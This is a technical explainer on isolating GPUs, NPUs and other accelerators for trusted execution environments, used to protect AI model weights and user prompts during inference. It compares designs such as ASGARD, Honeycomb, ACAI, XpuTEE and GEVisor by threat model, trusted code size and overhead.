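# Hardware isolation of accelerators for trusted execution environments

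## What does an enclave expose when it uses an accelerator?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected environment whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read and whose code outsiders can check. Intel, AMD and Arm build TEEs into their CPUs, but most of the arithmetic in AI models runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs, TPUs and NPUs. In a server, accelerators usually sit on separate cards and connect to the CPU over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards. Many accelerators have no TEE features, so data leaves the protected environment when the CPU passes it to them.

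Hardware isolation is meant to close that gap from outside the accelerator. It reserves an unprotected accelerator for one TEE through the hypervisor, CPU core allocation, PCIe routing and permissions on memory ranges. Whether this is enough depends on what the TEE would otherwise expose and to whom.

### Basic terms

The field has no single accepted definition of a TEE, as Schneider, Masti and colleagues noted in *SoK* (2022), a survey of TEEs on CPUs. (The letters stand for "systematization of knowledge".) A workable definition for AI comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper that a security company and an AI developer published in June 2025. Under it a TEE has three properties. Even the kernel of the operating system cannot reach its memory. Debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and counters do not work inside it. And it can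 produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.)

An enclave is the program or whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. With Intel SGX, an older design that protects single processes, developers have to split an application into a trusted and an untrusted part, as Wang and Oswald explain in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA instead protect a complete virtual machine, including its operating system. This kind of enclave is called a confidential virtual machine.

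Attestation is signed proof of which code started in an enclave. Trusted hardware or firmware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash over the enclave's initial memory, and signs a report that contains it. A remote party releases something valuable, typically a decryption key, only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the value it expects. The proof does not show that the code is free of bugs. It is also worth little if there is a fault in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

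The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and sets which memory and devices each may use. It controls memory mainly through the second-stage page table (EPT on Intel, NPT on AMD, stage 2 on Arm). A virtual machine's own page tables translate a program's addresses into what the virtual machine treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor's table translates those into locations in real memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor has total control. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what a hostile hypervisor can do: read and write all host memory, rewrite the second-stage table, inject interrupts, pause or copy a running machine, and control the devices presented to it. SEV-SNP addresses most of these threats. The memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and the hardware checks a table of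 page owners to detect any attempt to swap one page for another. Memory encryption does little to limit the hypervisor's control over devices.

### The path of one job

Suppose an enclave holds a model's weights and a user's prompt, and needs a GPU to run the model. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) and *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describe the path such a job takes before proposing protected designs, Graviton and HIX.

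A GPU job begins with the driver, which is normally part of the operating system. The driver allocates GPU memory and writes the page tables that separate one job's memory from another's. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore map the victim's GPU memory into their own job.

The CPU accesses the card through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The card's registers and memory appear at ordinary memory addresses, which software reads and writes like any others. Each access goes through several stages.

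1. The CPU's memory management unit turns a virtual address into a physical one. It follows page tables that the operating system maintains and, in a virtual machine, the hypervisor's second-stage table as well.
2. Routing registers in the CPU, which the BIOS fills at boot, separate device addresses from main memory.
3. The PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU and memory to the tree of PCIe devices, wraps the access in a packet and routes it to the card according to registers of its own.

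Privileged software can interfere with the mapping and the routing. If it maps the card's addresses into another process, that process can read GPU memory or rewrite GPU registers. If it changes the routing, the enclave's writes go somewhere else. In *SoK*, a survey of accelerator TEEs from the NDSS security conference of February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues add a worse variant, where the attacker redirects the job to an emulated device and watches the whole computation there.

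The enclave's GPU commands are also exposed. The GPU's runtime library writes groups of commands into a command buffer in host memory, records each group's size and offset in a second buffer, and then writes a pointer into a GPU register over MMIO. This register write triggers the GPU's command processor to fetch the group. Both buffers are in memory that the driver allocated, so a hostile operating system can edit the commands before the GPU reads them. For example, it can change which program the GPU runs or the parameters that the program receives.

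Bulk data moves separately, by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads and writes host memory without the CPU. The commands give a source and a destination, and a copy engine on the GPU transfers the data. The IOMMU sits between the device and host memory and translates and checks the addresses the device uses.

Devices normally cannot access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. On SEV-SNP, the IOMMU blocks such access, except on current processors with devices that support TDISP, a newer protocol. The enclave instead copies data into a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory outside its protection, where the device can read it. This is harmless for a disk or network card, because the enclave encrypts the data first and the device only has to store or forward ciphertext. But a GPU has to compute on the data. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint,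 Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory. If the accelerator cannot decrypt, the enclave has to put weights and prompts into the shared buffer unencrypted, where the hypervisor and any other device with DMA access to the buffer can read them.

The IOMMU matters in the opposite direction too. *GPUBreach* (2026), an attack that starts from a compromised GPU, shows the difference: without an IOMMU such a GPU can reach all of the CPU's memory, and with one it can reach only the driver memory that the system has assigned to it. (That was still enough to gain root privileges, because the driver accepted a message count from the GPU without checking it.)

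Data passes between the enclave and the accelerator over the PCIe link. Unless the two ends encrypt it, anyone with a probe on the bus can read or tamper with the packets.

The GPU's command processor starts the program, and the weights, prompt and intermediate results stay in device memory while it runs. Host software may reach that memory over MMIO, and a second job on the same card may reach it through altered page tables. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list memory dumps and performance counters, debugging features that can leak the same data. The answer returns by DMA to a host buffer and is exposed in the same way as the input was.

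A CPU enclave alone does little to protect a computation that runs on a GPU. Volos and colleagues observe that when a program multiplies two matrices on a GPU, an attacker with privileged access can easily recover the matrices and their product, even if the program runs in an enclave.

### Who the attacker is

Two kinds of secret travel this path, usually with different owners: the model's weights and the user's private prompts and answers. The model owner has spent heavily on the weights and may also fear what a thief would do with them. RAND's report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic follow here, strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose capabilities are dangerous enough to attract state-sponsored thieves. The service provider owns the machine and would like to assure both the model owner and the user that it can't see their secrets. Computing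 on encrypted data is still too slow at this scale, so inference needs the weights and the user's data unencrypted at the same time, and a leak at the accelerator can expose both.

The whitepaper's threat model assumes that the attacker completely controls every machine in the system, including the host that loads the enclave, as well as the surrounding network and storage. Each party also treats the others as potential attackers. The operating system is therefore hostile in every case, but designs differ in whether the attacker also controls the hypervisor and whether the attacker has physical access to the hardware. These differences determine which controls are effective.

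If an attacker controls the operating system but not the hypervisor, the hypervisor can still give only the enclave access to the accelerator. Wang and colleagues credit hypervisor-level access control with keeping a compromised operating system away from the victim's data and the accelerator's MMIO registers.

If the attacker also controls the hypervisor, that protection is gone, because the attacker can now write the table that enforced it. Protection must then come from something the hypervisor cannot change, such as firmware at a higher privilege level, a filter on the bus, or the CPU itself. For HIX, Jang and colleagues modified the memory management unit and the PCIe root complex so that privileged software could not remap or reroute the GPU once the enclave had claimed it. They had to emulate the changes because no CPU on sale included them.

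SEV-SNP and TDX exist to take the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base, but a scheme in which the hypervisor reserves the accelerator puts it back. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the whitepaper, acknowledges this reliance on the hypervisor. In its design, a small trusted program decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator, and runs in a separate virtual machine that the hypervisor isolates. Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to keep the hypervisor and the data centre secure, because the means of sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established.

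An attacker may also have physical access to the hardware. Schneider and colleagues distinguish attackers who insert a device into the memory bus or the PCIe link from those who open the chip package or manipulate its voltage. No design in their survey defends against the second kind. Only encryption works against the first, because these attackers bypass access controls by reading the wires directly.

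Published designs draw this line in different places, which makes their security claims hard to compare:

- HIX excludes physical attacks on the PCIe link and the GPU. Jang and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off of leaving the GPU unmodified.
- Graviton includes snooping on the PCIe and memory buses. Volos and colleagues trust only what lies inside the CPU and GPU packages.
- NVIDIA's confidential GPUs face an attacker who can watch and alter PCIe traffic, flash firmware, and detach a GPU and attach it elsewhere, according to Gu and colleagues.
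- SEV-SNP excludes probes on the memory bus. As Asad and colleagues point out, the cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, so a customer distrusts it in the first role and trusts it in the second.

None of the four guarantees availability, because whoever controls the host can always switch the job off. HIX and Graviton also do not cover side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or access patterns, and SEV-SNP does not eliminate them.

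### Native support and bridging

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to bringing an accelerator into a confidential system.

An accelerator with native support has its own TEE features: isolation, encryption and attestation. It receives ciphertext, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the output before sending it back. In one variant, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the host forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. In the other, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it on, so both the CPU and the accelerator need a TEE. NVIDIA's H100 uses the second variant, and its confidential computing feature requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's Hopper generation as the first commercial GPU line with confidential computing.

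The second approach bridges the CPU enclave to the accelerator. Here the accelerator has no TEE features, or the operator leaves them unused, and controls outside it attach it to one enclave as a hardware extension. Bridging comes in two forms:

- **Hardware-enforced TEE-only access.** Features of the CPU or hypervisor ensure that only the TEE can access the accelerator. The whitepaper's examples are CPU core allocation, where only cores assigned to the TEE may run code that accesses the accelerator, and write-only memory regions for inputs and outputs.
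- **The entire virtual machine as the TEE.** The accelerator belongs to the virtual machine and so, by definition, lies inside the confidential boundary. The price is a larger attack surface, because the machine's operating system and services are now inside as well. (Whether the definition holds up in practice depends on the cloud service.)

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging in general is "not airtight, and may be susceptible to some attacks", including certain side-channel attacks, because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. That is a rather mild description of the risk from an attacker with a probe on the bus, who can read the weights in plaintext without a side channel.

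For the solution to be considered secure, the whitepaper also requires memory encryption, isolation within the accelerator, and disabled debugging and monitoring features on the accelerator. The enclave must enable these protections correctly, and the whitepaper lists failure to do so as a risk. These requirements are demanding for a chip that, under this approach, need not support confidential computing at all. At least the last two depend on the accelerator itself, so securing the hypervisor or the PCIe bus cannot provide them. The whitepaper also considers only a single accelerator attached to a host. It does not cover the fast links, such as NVLink, that connect several accelerators, although large models commonly run on more than one.

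### Where bridging sits among published designs

Wang and colleagues collected 51 accelerator TEE designs, 41 of them from 2022 or later, and sorted them by where the controlling component sits. Host-type designs put this component in privileged software or firmware on the CPU side. Accelerator-type designs put it in the accelerator or in extra security hardware next to it. Mixed designs divide the work between the two sides.

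| Type | Designs | For separate accelerators (typically cloud) | For accelerators integrated with the CPU (typically phones and edge devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-type | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Accelerator-type | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Bridging corresponds most closely to the host-type group, but the two classifications differ for some designs. The whitepaper classifies accelerators by whether they have TEE features of their own. Three of the accelerator-type designs (HETEE, ccAI and one by Dhar and colleagues) place a security controller on the I/O path, outside the accelerator. Those accelerators are therefore also bridged under the whitepaper's definition, although the survey groups them with NVIDIA's H100.

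The split between separate and integrated accelerators matters more for AI in data centres. Most host-type designs protect small integrated accelerators, often Arm GPUs, that share memory with the CPU. Only five, including HIX, protect a separate accelerator. None of the four industry designs is host-type. The H100 is accelerator-type, and the TDISP-based schemes from Intel, AMD and Arm are mixed. The survey covers research published at leading conferences and a few mainstream products, so its counts are weak evidence of what cloud companies run.

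Wang and colleagues find that 30 of the 51 designs lack encryption in host memory, in accelerator memory or on the link, which a physical attacker could exploit. They still recommend the host type to cloud providers that use commercial accelerators, because a provider can change and later patch its own privileged software and firmware but cannot redesign another company's chip.

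## How can a hypervisor reserve an accelerator for one enclave?

The hypervisor writes the second-stage page tables, which determine which virtual machines can reach an accelerator over MMIO. It can therefore give the accelerator to one virtual machine and hide it from all the others. This requires no security features on the accelerator itself.

### How a page table hides a device

The second-stage table divides addresses into pages, usually of 4 KB, and a device's registers take up one or more physical pages. If the hypervisor adds an entry that maps a guest address to one of these pages, the guest can use the device. Without such an entry, no guest address leads to the registers. The guest's operating system can't get around this by changing its own page tables, because the second-stage table still translates the resulting addresses.

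When a guest tries to access an address without a valid entry, the CPU stops the instruction and passes control to the hypervisor in what is called a trap. The hypervisor can report an error to the guest, shut it down, or inspect the attempted access and carry it out on the guest's behalf.

Page tables suit this job better than some alternatives. Wang and colleagues compare them with the memory filters that Arm firmware controls. The filter in TrustZone, Arm's older TEE, works in blocks of at least 32 KB and supports a limited number of regions. The newer check in Arm CCA works on 4 KB pages but cannot allow reads while blocking writes. Page tables support any number of 4 KB regions and set read and write permissions separately.

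*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) works out the whole life cycle of a reserved NPU, a small AI accelerator used in phones and embedded boards. It builds on protected KVM (pKVM), a hypervisor in the Android kernel. pKVM gives each page of physical memory exactly one owner: the host, a guest, or a small trusted monitor. An owner can donate or lend a page, and the monitor enforces ownership through the second-stage tables. ASGARD applies the same rule to the pages that hold the NPU's registers.

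1. At boot, before untrusted software can interfere, the monitor takes ownership of the pages that hold the accelerator's reset control and the IOMMU's registers. It finds their addresses in a hardware description that the bootloader has verified.
2. An enclave asks for the accelerator with a call that names the device and the guest address where its registers should appear. The monitor agrees only if the accelerator was part of this enclave's configuration at startup and no enclave currently holds it.
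3. The monitor maps the register pages for the enclave (four of them on the test chip) and sets the IOMMU so that the accelerator can reach the enclave's memory. No other virtual machine has a mapping to the registers, and neither does the host.
4. While the enclave holds the accelerator, its driver reads and writes the registers directly, without stopping in the monitor.
5. When the enclave releases the accelerator, the monitor removes the mappings and flushes the CPU's cached copies of them, since a stale copy would let the old owner keep using the device. It also resets the accelerator to clear leftover data before a new owner can use it.

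Acquiring or releasing the NPU takes at most a few hundredths of a millisecond. The host still manages the machine's resources, so it can take the NPU back even if the enclave hasn't released it. To protect the enclave's secrets, the monitor wipes the reclaimed pages and removes the enclave's mappings before the host gets access.

An accelerator is connected to its owner through DMA and interrupts as well as register pages. The IOMMU has to check the DMA separately. Interrupts, which a device sends to report that it has finished or needs help, go to the host first in ASGARD. A hostile host can forge one and make the driver continue with incomplete results. Moon and colleagues think stealing a model this way would be hard, though they don't rule it out, and they suggest that the monitor could check that interrupts are genuine. The host can also learn something about the model's architecture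 by timing the interrupts, because the NPU raises one whenever it reaches an unsupported operation.

Interrupts were also the main source of overhead. On a Rockchip RK3588S, a commercial chip with a built-in NPU, MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, ran 2.01% slower than without protection. A small language decoder initially ran 33.88% slower because each unsupported operation forced the CPU to leave the enclave and return. When Moon and colleagues grouped those operations together, the slowdown fell to 3.26%.

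### When the hypervisor is the attacker

A hostile hypervisor that writes the second-stage table can map the accelerator's pages for itself, or give the enclave an emulated accelerator. To prevent this, designers have to take control of the table away from the ordinary hypervisor.

One way is to split the hypervisor into a small monitor and a larger part that creates virtual machines and manages memory. In pKVM, the larger part runs in the host kernel, at a lower privilege level than the monitor, and can change second-stage tables only through the monitor. The bootloader verifies the monitor before it runs, and remote parties can use attestation to check that the platform is genuine.

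Reserving an accelerator this way is worthwhile only if the monitor stays small. The pKVM monitor has about 12,000 lines of code. ASGARD adds roughly 2,000 for an IOMMU driver and 200 for the rules on assigning and reclaiming the NPU. Moon and colleagues left another 13,000 lines, which manage power and clocks, in the untrusted host. This is safe on their chip because the IOMMU and the NPU share a power supply and clock, so a host that switches off the IOMMU to escape its checks also switches off the NPU. On a chip with separate power supplies, the same design could let the host disable the checks while the NPU keeps running.

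Arm CCA includes a separate trusted manager, a small program called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). The hardware assigns each page of memory to one of four "worlds". The ordinary hypervisor runs in the normal world and cannot access the realm world, where confidential virtual machines run. The RMM writes the second-stage tables for the realm world. Only the most privileged firmware can move a page between worlds.

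On AMD SEV-SNP, a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) can't by itself keep another virtual machine away from a GPU. The SVSM runs inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the machine's own operating system, and it can inspect what that operating system does and refuse to pass secrets to a GPU. But the host hypervisor still writes the second-stage table, and without AMD's newer extension for trusted devices, SEV-SNP's page-owner checks protect ordinary memory but not a GPU's registers.

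This design still requires trust in whatever controls the table, but that is now a smaller program that outsiders can identify and, in principle, review, rather than a large hypervisor under the provider's control. The provider also has to agree to run its own hypervisor with fewer privileges. That agreement may be harder to get in a data centre than on a phone, where one company usually supplies the whole system.

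### Checking GPU programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove both the operating system and the GPU driver from the trusted computing base. The application runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine with an SVSM. The driver runs in a second, sandboxed virtual machine, with a small security monitor as its hypervisor.

The driver works as usual, but the monitor intercepts every access it makes to the GPU's registers. The monitor lets the driver initialise the card only in the expected order. It also records which application owns each page of GPU memory, and stops the driver from mapping one application's private page into another's address space.

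To enforce a correct order, the monitor needs a model of correct behaviour. Mai and colleagues could find no public specification for their card, an AMD Radeon RX 6900 XT, so they recorded what the normal driver did and studied its source code. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed. The bugs are good evidence that the driver should not be trusted. The work needed to model this card also suggests how much work it would take to support a new one.

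Honeycomb needs more than control over registers because it lets several applications that distrust each other share one GPU. A program running on the GPU could try to read another application's data or rewrite its own code. When an application loads a GPU program, a component called the validator therefore checks the program's machine code to work out which addresses it could access. Honeycomb divides the application's GPU address space into four regions with different permissions, and the application's programs may write only to the private region.

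Mai and colleagues illustrate the check with a program that fills a stretch of memory with a single value. It runs 128 groups of 256 threads. Thread *l* in group *g* writes a four-byte number to

address = base + 4 × (256*g* + *l*), where 0 ≤ *g* < 128 and 0 ≤ *l* < 256.

The largest value in the brackets is 32,767, so the program writes to 131,072 bytes, starting at the base address. The validator can derive this bound from the code, but not the base address, which the application supplies at launch. The developer therefore declares a precondition that the base must lie far enough below the top of the private region for the whole block to fit. The SVSM checks the actual value against the precondition at every launch. For a matrix multiplication, it makes 41 such checks, which take about 0.04 microseconds.

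The analysis works for matrix multiplication and most other neural network operations because their memory accesses follow regular patterns. It fails when an address depends on data that the program reads from memory, as in a[b[i]]. Developers then have to add a check that runs with the program. The language model BERT needed no such checks, while a program for training a small GPT model needed 44. That program also needed 1,529 preconditions, though a script could generate many of them. Getting frameworks such as PyTorch to use the validated programs was a bigger practical problem, and Mai and colleagues ended up patching the GPU's runtime library instead.

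Honeycomb ran 23 applications on a server with two AMD EPYC 7443 processors, with results ranging from 11% faster to 27% slower than AMD's normal software. BERT ran 2% slower, and the GPT training program showed no slowdown. Both models are tiny by current standards, at 110 and 124 million parameters, but matrix multiplication also dominates larger models, so the overhead on computation might well stay low. Data transfer slowed much more because Honeycomb encrypts everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU. The peak copying rate fell from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second, the limit of what one CPU core could encrypt. One graph-search program that made 108,000 tiny transfers ran 42% slower once they were encrypted.

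Applications can exchange data on the GPU without encryption because every program there has passed the validator. This was up to 529 times faster than sending the data through an encrypted buffer in host memory.

The prototype does not fully protect against a hostile hypervisor. Mai and colleagues had not enabled SEV-SNP for the sandbox because of complications in passing the GPU through to it, so the monitor that guards the GPU ran without the protection meant to keep out the host hypervisor. The design also assumes a trusted path from the CPU to the GPU's registers. If the hardware does not provide one, the security monitor has to start before the ordinary hypervisor and run that hypervisor as a guest, which adds the BIOS and the rest of the boot process to the trusted computing base.

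Mai and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can't tap the GPU's memory, since modern GPUs usually have it inside the chip package. But their test card, the RX 6900 XT, has its memory in separate chips on the circuit board.

### Letting Arm's realm manager assign the device

*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and focuses on securing that machine's control of the accelerator. It extends Arm's RMM and firmware and leaves the driver and applications unchanged.

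The ordinary hypervisor still resets and configures the accelerator, and moves the pages for its registers, memory and configuration into the realm world. The hypervisor can then no longer access those pages. The RMM checks that the hypervisor has handed over every page of each range, and that no page belongs to two virtual machines.

Next, the firmware confirms that no other virtual machine has the accelerator. It sets up keys for PCIe IDE, which encrypts packets on the link, and then asks the accelerator for a signed report on its identity and firmware. The keys come first so that if an attacker swaps the card after they are in place, the new card can't decrypt the traffic. The RMM adds the report to the virtual machine's own attestation, so a remote user can check both. The accelerator stays with that virtual machine until the machine is destroyed, which avoids having to move it between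 running enclaves.

ACAI protects against a hostile hypervisor better than Honeycomb's prototype does. For example, an emulated accelerator cannot produce a genuine attestation report. But ACAI requires an accelerator with its own TEE features, so it does not solve the problem for chips without them. It is better seen as the CPU's half of native TEE support.

The evidence for this design is also limited. No CPU with Arm CCA was available, so Sridhara and colleagues used Arm's official simulator and a workaround to connect it to two real devices, an old NVIDIA GeForce GTX 460 SE and an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits). This setup could not test device attestation or link encryption, and much of the security argument depends on them.

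On average, ACAI needed 43.5% more CPU instructions than an unprotected system for GPU programs and 12.1% more for FPGA programs. These figures don't measure running time, and Sridhara and colleagues don't claim that they represent real CCA processors. Startup accounts for a good part of the GPU figure. In one short benchmark, initialisation made up 72% of the total and needed about five times as many instructions as normal. Startup overhead would matter little for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days, though later data transfers would still add overhead. Giving the accelerator access to all of the virtual machine's memory at the start, instead of requesting access from the RMM before each transfer, made the GPU programs about 26% faster.

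A comparison with the usual bounce buffer, where software encrypts all data before the accelerator receives it, may be more useful. For the GPU programs, the bounce buffer needed 26.8 times as many instructions as ACAI. The simulated CPU used slow encryption software, which inflates the gap. Sridhara and colleagues still estimated a 16- to 19-fold difference in transfer overhead using measurements from a real Arm board with encryption instructions.

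### Leaving the data unencrypted

XpuTEE (2025) joins a CPU enclave and a GPU enclave without encrypting the data that passes between them. Its designers report an average overhead of 2.48%. According to Wang and colleagues, it combines Intel SGX or TDX with an ordinary NVIDIA RTX 3080. Its control layer runs in VMX root, the CPU mode that Intel provides for hypervisors, and can control second-stage page tables from there. This lets XpuTEE support older GPUs without changing them.

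Of the three server designs, this one comes closest to the whitepaper's hardware-enforced TEE-only access. It also has the weakness the whitepaper warns about. Wang and colleagues list it among the designs that expose plaintext to a physical attacker on the PCIe link and in the card's memory chips.

It is unclear how much this speeds up AI. Honeycomb encrypts its transfers and still ran BERT with an overhead of about 2%. The two averages cover different programs on different hardware, so comparing them can't answer the question. But an unencrypted link should help a model that stays on the GPU and does a lot of arithmetic per byte much less than it helps programs that constantly move data back and forth.

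### Inside or outside: the accelerator driver

The largest difference between these designs is whether the enclave includes the accelerator's driver. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues count, 23 put the driver inside an enclave, 19 use an enclave but leave the driver outside, and nine use no enclave on the CPU. The split is nearly even for separate accelerators, with 12 inside and 14 outside. Designs for accelerators integrated with the CPU more often put the driver inside, with 11 inside and 5 outside.

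The main argument for leaving the driver out of the trusted code is its size. Mai and colleagues counted 607,689 lines in the parts of AMD's kernel driver that their one card needs, plus 397,151 lines in ROCm, the software that connects applications to the driver. Honeycomb's trusted code totals 82,738 lines, more than half of which are the standard runtime for the Rust programming language. The equivalent Linux kernel code, including the driver, totals about 1.5 million lines.

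ACAI's trusted computing base for a GPU is 26.1 million lines of code. Sridhara and colleagues added only 3,704 of them, and almost all the rest is the guest's Linux kernel. The total is about 300 times Honeycomb's, but that ratio overstates how much more trust ACAI requires. ACAI's total is about the size of the entire Linux source tree, most of which supports hardware that the virtual machine doesn't have, whereas Mai and colleagues counted only what their machine needed for Honeycomb. The driver, its runtime library and the encryption code in Sridhara and colleagues' comparison system total about 203,000 lines for the GPU and 6,500 for the FPGA.

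In ASGARD, Moon and colleagues cut an enclave that includes the driver to 17.4 MB by removing everything the model didn't need. About a third of what remains is Rockchip's driver and runtime software, much of it proprietary, which they could not reduce.

A driver inside the enclave also gives the accelerator a way to attack the enclave. GPUBreach exploited a bug in a driver on the host, and a similar bug in the enclave's driver could expose the enclave.

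Wang and colleagues argue that the driver often doesn't need to be inside the enclave. It can allocate memory and schedule work without reading the data, so a design can encrypt the sensitive content and let an untrusted driver handle the rest. In their view, the driver has to go inside only when designers can't change the firmware, the trusted manager, the hardware or the accelerator's software. This exception applies widely, because a customer who rents an Intel or AMD server usually can't change the first three.

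The monitor also has to check what an untrusted driver does, because the driver can run jobs in the wrong order, replay old ones, or supply a false page-table address so that the monitor protects the wrong memory. Wang and colleagues describe a recent attack on designs for Arm GPUs that leave the driver untrusted, in which the attacker loaded malicious firmware into the GPU and used it to steal or alter protected data. Honeycomb relies on the GPU to verify the signature on its own firmware, which should block this particular attack if the check is sound. HIX moves the driver into an SGX enclave, so it doesn't have to guard against a hostile driver, but it has to trust all of the driver's code.

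| Design | What must work correctly, besides the CPU's TEE | Driver | Data between CPU and accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | Security monitor, SVSM, validator, path to the GPU's registers | Outside | Encrypted in software |
| ACAI | RMM, firmware, guest operating system, driver, accelerator's TEE features | Inside | Encrypted by the PCIe link (not tested) |
| XpuTEE | Control layer in VMX root; nobody taps the link | Outside | Plaintext |
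| ASGARD | pKVM monitor, TrustZone software, guest operating system, driver | Inside | Plaintext within one chip and its memory |

Whether to put a bridged accelerator's driver inside the enclave depends on which code someone is prepared to maintain. A driver inside the enclave works largely as the manufacturer supplied it, including all its bugs. If the driver stays outside, someone must write a monitor that encodes what the driver may do, and revise it when the hardware or the driver changes.

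## How does CPU core allocation limit who can reach the accelerator?

A second-stage page table can hide an accelerator from other virtual machines, but it doesn't distinguish between programs inside the same virtual machine. This is a problem when the enclave is a single process, as with Intel SGX, and shares a virtual machine with a hostile operating system. If the table lets the enclave reach the GPU's registers, it lets the operating system reach them too.

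One way to restrict access to the accelerator is core allocation, which lets only the TEE's cores run code that accesses it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not specify how to enforce this rule.

Access to the accelerator can be controlled per core because a core runs one program at a time, so it has one current owner. Each core also translates addresses through the second-stage table that the hypervisor has selected for it, so the hypervisor can include the accelerator's pages in one core's table and omit them from another's.

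On many server CPUs, each physical core runs two hyperthreads at once, and software sees each as a separate CPU. Each hyperthread can have its own second-stage table, so for access control they count as two cores. But they share the core's caches and execution units, which makes side-channel attacks between them much harder to prevent.

### Access that follows the enclave

*Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes a small hypervisor that applies per-core access on an unmodified Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPU. GEVisor runs beneath the operating system in VMX root mode. The enclave is an SGX process that contains the GPU's runtime library. The operating system and GPU driver stay outside the enclave and may be hostile, as may the cloud's usual hypervisor.

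SGX provides no protected route to a device, so the GPU's DMA buffer and MMIO region lie outside the enclave's protection. GEVisor leaves the data there unencrypted and controls access to it.

1. When the enclave starts, its runtime library sends GEVisor the enclave's ID and the virtual addresses and sizes of the two areas. The messages pass through a stretch of memory that GEVisor also protects.
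2. GEVisor works out the physical addresses itself, because a hostile operating system could supply false ones. It records the enclave ID, both addresses and the size in a table of protected regions.
3. It removes read and write permission for those pages from the second-stage table, so any attempt to use them causes a trap.
4. On a trap, GEVisor checks that the current process has a registered enclave ID and that the virtual and physical addresses match the table. If the check fails, it raises a fault in the operating system, which ends the offending process.

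Wu and colleagues consider two attacks from the CPU. In the first, the attacker tries to read the buffers from another core while the enclave is running. This fails because GEVisor grants access only to cores that are currently running the enclave.

In the second, the attacker waits for the enclave to stop and then runs on the core it has just left. The permission belongs to the whole core, not to the program, so the attacker would inherit it. GEVisor therefore has to revoke access every time the enclave stops, which can happen in three ways:

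- **The enclave calls outside code,** for example to make a system call. Its runtime library sends an exit message first, and GEVisor removes the core's permissions.
- **An interrupt or exception forces the enclave out.** The enclave gets no chance to send a message, so GEVisor has to detect the event itself and restore the protection.
- **The enclave ends or crashes.** GEVisor makes sure that the runtime library has cleared the DMA and command buffers before the operating system can use them again.

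The exit message is necessary because the instructions that enter and leave an SGX enclave are unprivileged, and a hypervisor can't trap them. Relying on this message puts the runtime library in the trusted computing base. The enclave must also wait for GEVisor to act on the message before leaving. Otherwise, the operating system would take over a core that could still reach the GPU.

The virtual CPUs of a complete virtual machine often share one second-stage table, so access granted to one virtual CPU would extend to the rest. Wu and colleagues also ran GEVisor with virtual machines under KVM, Linux's hypervisor, where they handle this by adding the virtual CPU's ID to the table of protected regions and flushing the core's cached address translations.

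GEVisor keeps a similar table for GPU contexts, the GPU's equivalent of processes. It records which enclave owns each context and checks the driver's accesses to the context's pages, so several enclaves can share one GPU.

### What the reserved cores do

GEVisor reserves a few CPU cores, called I/O cores, for itself. These cores never run enclaves, and Wu and colleagues describe them as a performance optimisation that the design doesn't require, so they aren't an example of the whitepaper's rule, though they resemble one.

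I/O cores are used because traps are slow. To check one page access with a trap, the CPU has to leave the enclave, leave the guest, re-enter the guest and re-enter the enclave. The enclave can instead queue a list of its accesses and keep working while an I/O core checks them. Batching is faster than trapping once the enclave sends about 10 requests at a time if the same core handles them, or 23 if another core does.

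The queue can check only what the enclave reports. An attacker would report nothing, so security must still come from the permissions on ordinary cores.

### Proof and cost

A remote user has to trust both GEVisor and the enclave, so both need attestation. GEVisor starts after the machine has booted, through an Intel feature that measures code before launching it. A TPM, a security chip on the motherboard, signs GEVisor's measurement, and SGX signs the enclave's. The TPM's key also certifies the enclave's attestation key, which links the two signed measurements to the same machine. The TPM takes about 197 milliseconds to sign and SGX about 11, which is negligible for a model that runs for hours.

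GEVisor has roughly 3,800 lines of code, which is small enough to verify formally. Wu and colleagues used the proof language Dafny to show that, in their model of the design, software outside the enclave can neither learn from the enclave's GPU traffic nor influence it. They proved a similar property for separate GPU contexts. They then checked the actual code with CBMC, a tool that searches C programs for violations of stated conditions.

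CBMC couldn't handle the loops in the code that looks up physical addresses, so Wu and colleagues audited that code by hand. This leaves an important gap in the proofs, because the code determines which pages GEVisor protects. The proofs also assume that the CPU, the GPU and the system firmware are trustworthy.

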